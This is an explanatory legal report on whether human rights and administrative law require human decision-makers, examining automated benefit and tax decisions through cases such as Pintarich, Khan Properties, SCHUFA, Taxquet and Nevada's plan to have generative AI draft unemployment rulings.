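# Whether human rights law presupposes human decision-makers who can explain and empathise

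## The claim and the law it is about

Human rights law is the part of international and constitutional law that limits what states may do to people and sets out what states owe them. Its founding texts date from the decades after the Second World War, when officials and judges made practically every decision those texts cover. Public authorities now leave many such decisions to software, including who gets a benefit, how much they get and for how long. Some lawyers and philosophers think this conflicts with the law's assumption that the decision-maker is a human who can explain a decision and grasp what it does to the person it affects. Others think the law sets standards of treatment, and that a well-built system could meet them, perhaps more often than a tired official does.

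Suppose a disabled woman receives a public allowance that pays for 28 hours of home care a week. She moves in with her sister and reports the new address, as the rules require. Overnight, the agency's software recalculates her entitlement, counts her sister as an available carer, and cuts the allowance to 17 hours from the first of the next month. She learns of the cut from a letter, and no official opened her file before it was sent. The data were correct, and a careful official applying the same rules would also have arrived at 17 hours.

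Real cases usually come to light because something went wrong. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *'I just wanted to give up'*, reported on Marie Noon of Brighton, Michigan, who was eligible for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. The state denied her coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, and reversed the denial only after she had pushed back for months. Nobody defends a decision like that, whether a person or software made it, so the case settles little about whether software may decide at all. The care allowance case is harder because the decision was accurate, so any fault in it must be something other than a mistake about eligibility.

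### The instruments and whom they bind

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, is a resolution, not a treaty. The United Nations' *The International Bill of Human Rights* (1978) describes it as the first step towards a bill of rights with "legal as well as moral force". The legal force came with two treaties, the Covenants of 1966, which took effect in 1976.

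The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the more important of the two for this subject. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR), in *Particularities of the procedures under the different treaties* (2013), summarises it as covering the right to life, fair trial, freedom of expression, equality before the law and the prohibition of discrimination. Each state that joins must respect and ensure these rights for everyone in its territory and under its jurisdiction, and must provide an effective remedy when someone violates them. People can also complain to the Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, if their state has accepted that procedure. The other Covenant, on economic, social and cultural rights, is more directly relevant to the care allowance. Langford (2020) points out in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that its Article 9 recognises everyone's right to social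 security.

Europe has two further instruments. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and a court in Strasbourg hears complaints from individuals against them. Article 6, on the right to a fair hearing, and Article 8, on respect for private and family life, recur in arguments about automation. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, binding since 2009, applies to the EU's own institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. It opens with human dignity and includes a separate right to the protection of personal data.

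All five instruments are addressed to public authorities. As Shany (2023) explains in *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law*, human rights law has traditionally dealt with the relation between governments and the people under their authority. It reaches private companies mostly through the state's duty to regulate them. A welfare agency that buys its software from a contractor therefore remains answerable for what the software does to claimants.

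Few people who lose eleven hours of care a week will complain to the UN human rights bodies in Geneva or the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and the Court would require them to go through their national courts first. They are more likely to encounter human rights law indirectly, through administrative law and data-protection law. Administrative law, the domestic law on how public bodies decide, requires the agency to stay within its powers, to hear the person affected and, in many countries, to give reasons. A court or tribunal can set the decision aside if the agency did not do so. Data-protection law addresses automation explicitly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) applies to companies as well as authorities. Its Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision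 based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has wide exceptions, including one for national laws that authorise the automation and provide safeguards, so a statute could well permit what happened to the woman with the care allowance. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) surveyed the idea of such a right in Europe and the United States and found that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

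### Solely automated decisions and decision support

Much depends on the word "solely". Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, distinguishes systems that fully replace human decision-making from systems that support it. In this report, a *solely automated decision* is a decision about a person reached by technical means, with no human weighing the outcome before it takes effect. *Decision support* means that a system scores, ranks or recommends while an official formally decides. The cut to the care allowance was solely automated. If the software had shown a caseworker "17 hours" and a "confirm" button, it would have been decision support, at least formally.

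Regulators and legislators define automated decisions slightly differently. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated where it runs "without human intervention". Taken literally, a single click on the button would count as intervention. British law is stricter. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* with new articles, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The word "meaningful" is there so that a token check doesn't count. As used below, *meaningful human involvement* requires a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome.

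In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, a lecture he gave as head of civil justice in England and Wales, Vos (2024) passes on a warning from the French administrative judge Marc Clément. An authority can get round the European rule by having the machine "advise" and an official sign off a long list of results. With thousands or millions of decisions on pensions, benefits and immigration, nobody will have the time or money to question them.

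In Australian aged care, a human assessor is present but has no authority over the result. Assessors use a digital application, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to find out what support older people need, and algorithms then set each person's funding class and priority for home care. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the law gives assessors no power to replace the result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. On the definition above, these are solely automated decisions, although an assessor meets the applicant. The Ombudsman called the administration of the system unreasonable without testing whether its clinical results were correct, so the case resembles the invented one in that the objection did not depend on proof of error.

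*Human review* means that a person reconsiders an automated outcome, either before it takes effect or afterwards, on appeal.

### The claim as an argument

Reduced to its steps, the claim runs like this:

1. Human rights law requires decisions about people to be reasoned, explicable and responsive to suffering.
2. Only human beings can give reasons, explain themselves and respond to suffering.
3. So a decision without human review cannot satisfy human rights law, however accurate it is.

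The nearest thing to this in the literature is a short essay by the Berlin international lawyer Helmut Philipp Aust, *Undermining Human Agency and Democratic Infrastructures?* (2018). The essay starts from Article 1 of the Universal Declaration, under which all human beings are "endowed with reason and conscience" and should treat one another in a spirit of brotherhood. On Aust's reading, the state that owes people their rights is itself a collective of humans with duties to others. Because a human being made the decision, people can give reasons for it. The reasons may be terrible, but acting that way made sense to somebody, and others can reconstruct why. Aust links this ability to explain with the human capacity for empathy, which he says requires a sense for the possibility of suffering. Where algorithms exercise the authority, he argues, the bond between the person and the state begins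 to disappear.

Aust does not go as far as step 3. He writes that the foundations of human rights law "can start to wear thin" when automation becomes the norm, and he ends by calling for political debate rather than a prohibition. The numbered version is more definite than his, which makes it easier to see where it might fail.

Step 1 contains several demands, and a legal system could impose some without the others. For example, it might strictly enforce a duty to give reasons but have no doctrine requiring officials to respond to suffering. The step also doesn't specify whether each decision must meet the demands or only the state's handling of the matter as a whole. If each decision must, the cut to the care allowance seems to fall short. If only the overall handling must, the officials who wrote the allowance rules may have supplied the reasons in advance, and a tribunal may attend to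 the hardship later.

Step 2 is about machines and, less obviously, people. For machines, it matters whether the step means today's systems or any possible one. For people, anyone who defends the step has to say whether the law requires officials to think about each claimant or only to be able to. An official who confirms two hundred reductions in an afternoon has that ability but doesn't use it. If the ability is enough, the requirement seems rather empty. If officials have to use it, many human decisions fail along with the automated ones.

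The conclusion itself has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the woman has no complaint under human rights law as long as she can get an official to reconsider her case after the letter arrives. On the strong reading, the wrong was complete when the cut took effect without anyone having looked at her case, and a successful appeal two months later only repairs it. Vos and the Australian Ombudsman are concerned with the moment of decision. Much existing legislation requires only something closer to the weak reading.

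### Three senses of "presupposes"

The claim that human rights law *presupposes* human decision-makers can be about history, legal doctrine or the purpose of the law, and writers on the subject shift between these meanings.

The claim is very nearly true in the historical sense, since the drafters knew only human officials and wrote with them in mind. Some of the wording reflects this. Article 2(3) of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a remedy even where the violation was committed by "persons acting in an official capacity". But automated decisions arrived sooner than one might expect. Langford notes that Norway was already using fully automated legal decision-making to calculate housing benefits in 1972, six years after the UN adopted the Covenant and four years before it came into force.

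In the doctrinal sense, the claim is that only a human can comply with the rules as they now stand, so a court that applied the Covenant or the European Convention correctly would have to rule against a solely automated decision. In the justificatory sense, the claim is that the rules lose their purpose without humans, even where an automated decision complies with every word. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* makes a justificatory argument when it connects Article 22 with human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming the mere object of a machine decision.

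The historical claim about what the drafters had in mind does not entail the claims about the rules' meaning or purpose, as freedom of expression shows. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration protects the right to receive and impart information "through any media". In 1948 that meant print, radio, film and a little television. Shany sees little doubt that the right also covers social media, and he is equally clear that the reasons for protecting expression hold online as they do offline. So what the drafters had in mind fixed neither the rule's meaning nor its purpose. "Any media" is an open-ended phrase, and making decisions about people may differ from publishing to them in ways that matter. But any such difference has to come from the rules or their purpose, because the document's date does not establish it.

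Legal doctrine can also diverge from its purpose. The official who signs Clément's long schedule may comply with the text of Article 22 while defeating its purpose. Conversely, Vos doubts that Article 6 or Article 8 of the European Convention secures a human decision-maker, but thinks some decisions, such as taking a child from its parents, depend on human empathy. He therefore suggests a new right to "material human consideration" of such cases. This right would not obviously help the woman with the care allowance, since Vos counts the calculation of benefits among the mechanical tasks that people may be content to leave to machines.

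Aust affirms the claim in its justificatory sense, and Human Rights Watch (2018) does the same for criminal sentencing. Vos affirms it for a limited class of decisions, as a view about what the law should become. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), sees a new human right to a human decision already emerging. Langford is the sceptic among them and is wary of any account of the state that romanticises the humans in it.

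## Whether a machine can make a decision in law

The most literal form of the claim depends on what "decision" means. In ordinary speech, a decision is something somebody reaches, usually after some thought. If the law uses the word in the same way, software can produce outcomes but cannot decide anything. The letter that cut the care allowance from 28 hours to 17 would then have a more basic defect than a lack of reasons or compassion, because in law nobody had decided to cut anything. Lawyers call the thinking this view requires the "mental element" of a decision. On the rival view, a decision is whatever an authority issues with legal effect under its powers, regardless of what any official was thinking.

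The choice between the two views affects a person's legal protection. Once an authority has made a decision, the person affected can usually appeal or ask a court to review it, and the authority cannot simply go back on it. If an outcome is not a decision, the person may be unable to challenge it or hold the authority to it.

### The letter to Mr Pintarich

The best-known ruling that a decision requires a mental element is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerned a request to waive interest on a tax debt. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for $1,156,787.72, about $821,000 of it tax and about $335,000 interest. The Commissioner of Taxation could waive such interest if satisfied, for instance, that special circumstances made it fair and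 reasonable to do so. Pintarich's accountant asked the Tax Office to waive all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. Celantano had authority to waive any amount but wrongly believed his limit was $75,000.

The two men spoke by telephone in early December. According to Celantano's note, he asked Pintarich to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank. On 8 December the office sent a letter under a Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. This was only $17,352.68 more than the tax alone. Celantano had keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. He did not read the letter before it went out, and he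 could not explain afterwards how the sentence about interest had got in. The bank relied on the letter to lend Pintarich the money, and he paid on time.

The office then pursued the rest, refusing a full waiver in May 2015 and demanding $344,604.90 within fourteen days. A year later it waived part of the interest, partly because the December letter had misled Pintarich. He went to court and argued that the letter had already waived everything above the payout figure, and that the office could not use the same power again to reach a worse result.

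Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant that payment of the lump sum would clear the whole account. He still lost because, they held, a decision to waive the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expressed it, and Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. They accepted that people might see this as unfair, but thought such a mix-up unlikely to happen very often. In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

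The two-part test came from a refugee case, *Semunigus*. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry, and new submissions arrived later that day. The judge had to determine whether the decision was already final. Nobody doubted that the member had thought about his decision, so the judge did not need to say what happens when an official has not. Moshinsky and Derrington turned the judge's description of how officials normally decide into a condition for there being a decision at all. They did so cautiously, accepting that the description might not fit every issue.

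Justice Kerr dissented on this point. He would have looked at whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would see the outward act as a decision. Suppose Celantano had dictated a correct letter, a typist had got it wrong, and he had signed it unread. In Kerr's view that letter would plainly bind the office, and a letter produced from a template was no different. A court order is likewise a decision even where it fails to express what the judge intended. This approach has limits, since a dog catcher who sends out a tax demand has not made a decision and the recipient can ignore it, but Celantano had authority and was doing his job. Kerr added that the expectation of human thought behind every decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

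Kerr's argument seems stronger. Pintarich had only the letter to go on, while the evidence about the officer's state of mind came from the officer. If a decision requires a mental element, a citizen in that position cannot check whether one was made, and the authority can later deny that it was. The template made this worse, because an agency can disown a letter more easily when its officials have less room to think about it. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* reports a later statement in which the tax office explained that the system had not let the officer customise the text or the interest calculation.

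The ruling is narrower than it first looks. The Federal Court of Australia refused to let Pintarich argue contract or estoppel (the rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement on which another person has relied) because he had raised them too late. If he had raised them from the start, he might have held the state to its letter on one of those grounds. A human official also handled the file throughout, so the case concerned a mismatch between an official's thoughts and correspondence, not a solely automated decision.

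Its reasoning does apply to such decisions. If the cut to the care allowance was not a decision, the woman is presumably still legally entitled to her 28 hours. But she may also have nothing to appeal against, and if the same software had raised her allowance to 35 hours, the agency could have withdrawn the increase by arguing that nobody had considered it.

### Penalties without an officer

In Britain the same issue arose over the word "officer", because many tax statutes give a power to "an officer" rather than to the department, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). Khan Properties, a company, missed the 31 March 2017 deadline for its return and filed it on 16 May, after HMRC had sent out a penalty notice. Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reports that the notice came from a corporation tax office and named nobody, although it contained the words "I attach". Section 100 of the Taxes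 Management Act 1970 allowed an authorised officer to set a penalty at the amount that was correct or appropriate "in his opinion". Judge Richard Thomas of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, held that this required a "flesh and blood human being" (quoted in PwC's *Penalties for late filing of returns*). The penalty failed because HMRC's computer had made the assessment automatically.

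The next year, in the First-tier Tribunal's *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), a second judge, Nigel Popplewell, heard a company's appeal against £1,750 in penalties for three late returns. He directed HMRC to name the officer who had determined the penalties and to show how and when the officer had done so. HMRC asked for more time, then replied that its systems had issued the penalties automatically and that it could not name anyone. He allowed the appeal. He also noted that HMRC had itself relied on the distinction some years earlier, in the *Donaldson* litigation. The statute in that case required that "HMRC decide" on a penalty, and HMRC had argued that this wording did not require a particular officer, citing section 100 as an example of wording that did.

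*Donaldson* reached the Court of Appeal in 2016. According to Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual*, the judges accepted a general policy of penalising everyone whose return was more than three months late. They had considerable doubts about whether a computer programmed to apply the policy could give valid notice of the penalty, but did not have to decide the question.

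In *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal relied mainly on the idea of a policy made in advance. By statute, a notice requiring someone to file a tax return had to come from an officer, and the lower tribunal had expected a named officer to sign each one. On appeal the judges held that the notice had to go out under the authority of an HMRC officer, not a police constable for example, but that the officer did not have to be named or sign it. According to the evidence, a team of officers drew up criteria for who must file, computers scanned the database for people who met them, officers checked a sample of 200 cases by hand, and a contractor posted the paper notices. The judges found this sufficient because officers had chosen the criteria and the computer only found the people who met them.

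On this reasoning, the human thinking can take place before the individual case arises. This implies that only the handling as a whole must meet the law's demands, not each decision, which is a point the claim leaves open. That is easy to accept for a notice to file, since there is little to consider about any one taxpayer. It is harder to accept under section 100, where the officer needs an opinion about the right amount, and the Upper Tribunal did not overrule *Khan Properties*. It is harder still for a system that works out its own criteria from past data, because no team of officers has chosen them.

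### How legislatures have responded

Parliament legislated before the courts had settled the question. In October 2019 a Treasury minister announced, in a written statement, a law to confirm that automated tax notices were, and always had been, "fully authorised". The resulting provision, section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, allows HMRC as a body to do anything that an officer may do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", and with the same effect. The section applies as if it had always been in force, except to taxpayers who had won on the point before 11 March 2020 and whose victory still stood on that date.

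The Court of Appeal's decision in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) shows how this affected one taxpayer. Marano had filed no return for 2012/13. In 2017 HMRC assessed him for £5,744,219 in tax and added a late-filing penalty of £574,422. He challenged HMRC to prove that an officer was responsible for the original notice and the penalties, and HMRC produced only computer records. The Upper Tribunal found this evidence insufficient and would have ruled for him under the old law. But three months after his first hearing, Parliament had passed section 103, which removed the need for such proof. The Court of Appeal agreed, and Marano lost.

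Lawyers disagreed about how far the section goes. The law firm Travers Smith's *Section 103* (2020) took it to authorise the use of artificial intelligence, with retrospective effect. Lady Justice Asplin, who gave the judgment in the Court of Appeal, thought that it was not intended to. Both sides had agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, and she observed that a state body can act only through individuals, whether or not they use computers. She left open whether a process with no human involvement would be lawful. British tax law still assumes that people are involved in issuing a notice, but HMRC no longer has to show that any individual acted.

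Australia has been dealing with the problem one statute at a time. Kerr cited the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, still advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The default is therefore still a human decision-maker, unless Parliament provides otherwise.

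It has now done so for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people and is a close real counterpart to the care allowance. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that a bill permitting automated decisions within the scheme passed in August 2026. The Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) mentions protections and requirements for how this is to happen. Critics objected less to automation than to its range. While the bill was before Parliament, UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, pointed out that it expressly covered "discretion" and "evaluative" judgment as well as calculations with one right answer, so software could settle what support a person needs. *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, on the news aggregator Feedbagel, quotes a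 further category from the bill, cases that involve "a state of mind being formed". If those words survived into the final Act, Parliament has authorised computers to supply the state of mind that was missing from Pintarich's letter.

Another bill, by contrast, would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced it on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as a response to Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme that a royal commission found unlawful. The bill looks unlikely to pass. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) acknowledges that the government is preparing its own safeguards and is unlikely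 to support it. For now, *Pintarich* describes the background rule in Australia, and the NDIS legislation is a large exception to it.

Germany's general rule is section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. It allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the facts satisfy the rule, as when an office "may" waive interest. A margin of judgment is room to assess whether the facts satisfy the rule, without full review by the courts. The standard example is the marking of state examinations.

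An outcome that satisfies section 35a is a complete administrative act, with the same force as one signed by an official. German law therefore requires thought for certain tasks but does not make it part of the definition of an administrative act. Pintarich's request for a waiver would have had to go to an official, because an office with discretion can relieve hardship that a rule's drafters did not foresee. The care allowance is less clear. It depended on treating the sister as "available", which sounds like a matter of judgment, but German courts normally review such vague terms in full, and a vague term alone does not create a margin of judgment in the statutory sense.

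The German legislature did not apply this line everywhere. Separate provisions in the tax code and the code on social-benefit procedure allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case, and they do not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. A German care benefit would normally come under the social-benefit code, so the stricter rule would not protect care claimants, who might seem to need it most.

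### A score that counts as a decision

In the tax cases, the courts started from an outcome and looked for a human behind it. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023), there was a human decision-maker, and the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a machine had decided before the human did.

SCHUFA is Germany's main credit information agency. It uses data about a person to calculate the probability that they will repay a loan, and sends the result to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The data-protection authority in the state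 of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

On SCHUFA's account, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation of the score from either company, since the agency had made no decision and the lender did not know how the score had been calculated. The Court avoided this result by reading "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the result in concluding, carrying out or ending a contract. The Wiesbaden court had reported that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan case.

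The Australian majority's test requires a mental process, and no one at SCHUFA had considered whether OQ should get a loan, so under that test SCHUFA made no decision. European law could hardly adopt the test, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions, and there would be none if every decision needed a mental process. Article 22 and its safeguards therefore presuppose that a machine can decide.

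Awkwardly, the ruling makes whether SCHUFA has made a decision depend on what somebody else does later. The same score may be a decision when it goes to a bank that always follows it, but only information when it goes to a bank that weighs it against other things. The Court also did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Still, the test captures what matters to the applicant better than asking who last handled the file. It also bears on Clément's warning about officials who sign off long lists of machine results, because an authority whose officials almost always follow the machine will find it hard to argue that they made the decisions by signing.

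None of the tax rulings depended on human rights. The challenge in *Khan Properties* succeeded because of the wording of section 100, and Marano's failed because Parliament had passed section 103. Many statutes use words that assume a human being, such as "officer", "opinion" and "satisfied", but a legislature can remove them or provide that a computer's output will do instead. A claimant who wants a human official despite such a provision has to rely on law that ranks above ordinary legislation or constrains it, such as a constitution, EU law or the European Convention. If the statute behind the care allowance had a clause like section 103, the woman could no longer argue that nobody had decided to cut her hours. She could still complain that nobody had told her why her sister's presence was worth eleven hours of care a week, or had asked whether her sister was able to provide them.

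## The duty to give reasons

The letter about the care allowance gave a number of hours and a starting date. Suppose it had also included the sentence "An adult relative now lives at your address and is available to provide care." Lawyers would call that a reason, meaning a fact or point of law that someone offers to justify a decision. The software could have printed it. Whether it would satisfy human rights law depends on what the duty to give reasons is for, and on whether the sentence has to give the actual basis for the decision as well as be accurate about the sister.

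### Where the law imposes it

Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, on fair trial, does not expressly require courts to give reasons, but the Human Rights Committee has read that duty into it. Under paragraph 29 of General Comment No. 32 (2007), the Committee's guidance on the article, even a court that has excluded the public from a hearing must publish its judgment, including the essential findings, evidence and legal reasoning, with exceptions for juveniles, matrimonial disputes and the guardianship of children. Because a court must have legal reasoning in order to publish it, the duty to publish implies a duty to reason.

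Article 6 of the European Convention does not mention a duty to give reasons either, and the European Court of Human Rights inferred one in the same way. *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992) concerned an officer convicted by a Greek military court. He had five days to appeal and did not yet have the full judgment, so he could do little more than cite the provision under which he had been convicted. The Greek Court of Cassation dismissed his appeal as too vague. The European Court ruled in his favour, holding that courts must state the grounds for their decisions clearly enough for people to make use of an appeal. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a Spanish appeal court ordered a tenant's eviction without mentioning his argument that the landlord's claim came too late. The European Court found a violation because it could not tell whether the appeal court had rejected the argument or overlooked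 it. It also said that the extent of the duty varies with the nature of the decision.

The rules above govern courts, not welfare agencies. But *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) points out that Article 6 covers many disputes over welfare benefits, though not ordinary tax or immigration decisions. The duty to give reasons can also apply to the authority that made the original decision. In *Hentrich v. France* (1994), the Court found the authority's reasons too "summary and general" for Mrs Hentrich to contest them properly.

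Article 41 of the EU Charter is the only instrument here that addresses administrators directly. Its right to good administration includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". The text binds the EU's own institutions, but Galetta and Hofmann explain in *Evolving AI-based automation* (2023) that the same rights also bind national authorities as general principles of EU law. A care allowance based purely on national law would fall outside both the article and those principles.

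National law therefore matters most to the woman with the allowance, and it varies. Of the four countries that Olsen and colleagues compare, Denmark has a general duty to give reasons, France requires them mainly for unfavourable decisions, and Britain has no general duty but a growing list of exceptions. Germany has a general duty, but its Administrative Procedure Act can excuse authorities from it when they issue decisions in large numbers or by automatic means. Those who think automation threatens reasoned government would expect a stricter duty in such cases. Olsen and colleagues think the exemption has little value, since a computer can attach standard reasons with no extra effort.

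### What the reasons are for

Courts usually mention three purposes for giving reasons. Reasons guard against arbitrary power, because an official who has to write down grounds for a decision must first find some. They make an appeal possible, as the Greek officer discovered when he had to appeal without them. They also show people that somebody dealt with their case, which the Spanish tenant had no way of knowing.

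The same text can serve one purpose and fail another. An expert tribunal might be able to check the care allowance thoroughly from a formula and a list of weights, even if the woman learned nothing from them. A warm, well-written letter might persuade her that the agency had listened when it had not. Whether reasons guard against arbitrariness also depends partly on when they are written. An official who tries to justify a cut and finds that they can't may change the decision, but reasons added afterwards don't provide this safeguard, however good they are.

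### Justifications, motives and causes

If an official had made the cut and the woman asked why, he could answer in three ways. He could say that the rules deduct eleven hours when an available adult relative lives in the home. That is a *justifying reason*, which counts in favour of the decision whether or not anybody thought of it. He could say that he believed the sister was available and applied the rule. That is a *motivating reason*, the consideration on which he acted. Or he could say that he had slept badly and was in no mood to ring the sister and check. That is a mere *cause*. It helped produce the decision but does not justify it, and he did not treat it as a ground.

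The reason that justifies a decision is often also the reason that motivated it. The two differ when, for example, an authority refuses help because its budget has run out but cites a doctor's note that would also have supported refusal.

The law's wording points to the reasons that moved the decision-maker. Olsen and colleagues quote the EU requirement to give the considerations of fact and law "which determined the decision". They report that under Danish law the statement must be truthful and set out the grounds that actually led to the decision. An authority that cited the doctor's note to hide its budget problem would break that rule even if the note was sound. But stating the real motive is not enough. An official who truthfully gave his dislike of people who live with their sisters as the reason would not have justified the decision. The law therefore requires reasons that both justify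 the decision and actually led to it.

The duty to give reasons does not require an authority to explain what caused its officials to decide as they did. As Olsen and colleagues remark, no authority has to describe its caseworkers' neurological activity, upbringing or training. But if somebody alleges bias or bad faith, the official's mood, prejudices and private interests become evidence, because they suggest that the stated reasons were not the real ones.

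Stated reasons are *faithful* if they report what actually produced the decision. The law is meant to secure faithful reasons but has weak means of doing so. A court normally sees the case file and the decision letter, and if the letter is coherent and fits the file, the court has little cause to look further.

### Juries, which give no reasons at all

If human rights law strictly required every decision-maker to state reasons, the traditional jury would be unlawful. The Strasbourg court faced this problem in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). Richard Taxquet was tried in Liège with seven others for the murder of a senior politician and the attempted murder of the politician's partner. After a trial of more than two months, the presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury. Four concerned Taxquet, asking whether he was guilty of each crime and whether there were aggravating circumstances such as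 premeditation. The jury answered yes to all four without giving reasons. Belgian law allowed no ordinary appeal.

A first panel of the Strasbourg court found in 2009 that a jury's bare answers to vague questions could leave an impression of arbitrary justice, and that the jury's main considerations had to be made known. The British, Irish and French governments intervened when the case went to the seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber. Ireland questioned how jury trial, which is centuries older than the Convention, could now violate it. The Grand Chamber took a less demanding view than the panel. It held that Article 6 does not require jurors to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Directions from the judge, precise questions and a route of appeal can make up for the lack of reasons.

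Taxquet still won, because the four questions used the same wording for every defendant and mentioned no specific facts. He therefore could not tell what part the jury thought he had played, or why it believed the murder was premeditated. The judges contrasted this with the French trial of Maurice Papon, where the jury's answers to 768 questions were detailed enough to substitute for reasons.

The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016). A mother had admitted killing her five children, and the only dispute was whether she was responsible for her actions. By the end of the trial, three psychiatrists agreed that a severe mental disturbance had made her unable to control what she did. The jury convicted her without saying why it disagreed. The closest thing to an explanation was the sentencing judgment, which referred to her resolve and cold-bloodedness,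 but the professional judges who drafted it had not attended the jury's deliberations on guilt. The Court found this sufficient by ten votes to seven. It noted that the drafters had sat through the whole trial, that the twelve jurors had deliberated with them on the sentence and could comment, and that the text came out on the day of the verdict.

The UN Human Rights Committee took a similar approach in *T.L.N. v. Norway* (2014). A man complained that an appeal jury had convicted him by answering yes to five questions, without giving reasons. The Committee found no breach of his right to have a higher court review his conviction, because the first court had given a reasoned judgment, the appeal court had retried the whole case, and the questions to the jury had been precise and factually detailed.

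These rulings undermine the idea that a decision-maker must personally supply the reasons. They also support the case that the rule-based software behind the care allowance could meet the duty to give reasons. The program had to determine several narrow points to arrive at 17 hours, such as whether another adult lives at the address, how that adult is related to the claimant and how many hours the rules then deduct. A printout of those steps would resemble the 768 answers in Papon more than the four in Taxquet.

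The comparison with juries has limits. The Court tolerates silent juries because states have a legitimate wish to involve citizens in criminal justice. Belgium argued that the jury's composition was itself the main safeguard against arbitrary justice, an argument that cannot be made for benefits software. For professional judges, the Court kept to the ordinary rule that people understand a decision mainly through its reasons, and a welfare agency resembles a professional judge more than a jury. In *Lhermitte*, the Court also relied on a link between the people who decided and the people who wrote the reasons. One judge in *Taxquet* had already doubted whether reasons from outside the jury room could reflect what the jurors thought, and seven judges in *Lhermitte* thought the safeguards insufficient. If one program scores a claim and another writes a justification for the score, there may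 be no such link between the two.

### Nevada and the reasons nobody had

In Nevada, people who lose an unemployment benefit claim can appeal to a referee, who hears them and writes a ruling. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes the state employment department's plan to have generative AI draft these rulings. A Google cloud service processes the hearing transcript and documents, recommends that the referee approve, deny or modify the claim, and supplies an analysis. The department expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. At least one referee reviews each draft and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise the text and the department investigates the discrepancy.

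Although this is formally decision support, five minutes is hardly enough to read the transcript of a short hearing, let alone weigh it. The referee also sets off an investigation by disagreeing, but not by signing. A mistake may be hard to undo, because a district court hearing an appeal cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own.

Pasquale, an American law professor, has objections to automated decisions beyond the risk of error. He accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters, such as an online fishing licence, provided that people can appeal to a human being. For other decisions, he thinks the law should require both reasons and a human being to do the reasoning. In his view, a language model only predicts the words that someone who had understood the claimant would use.

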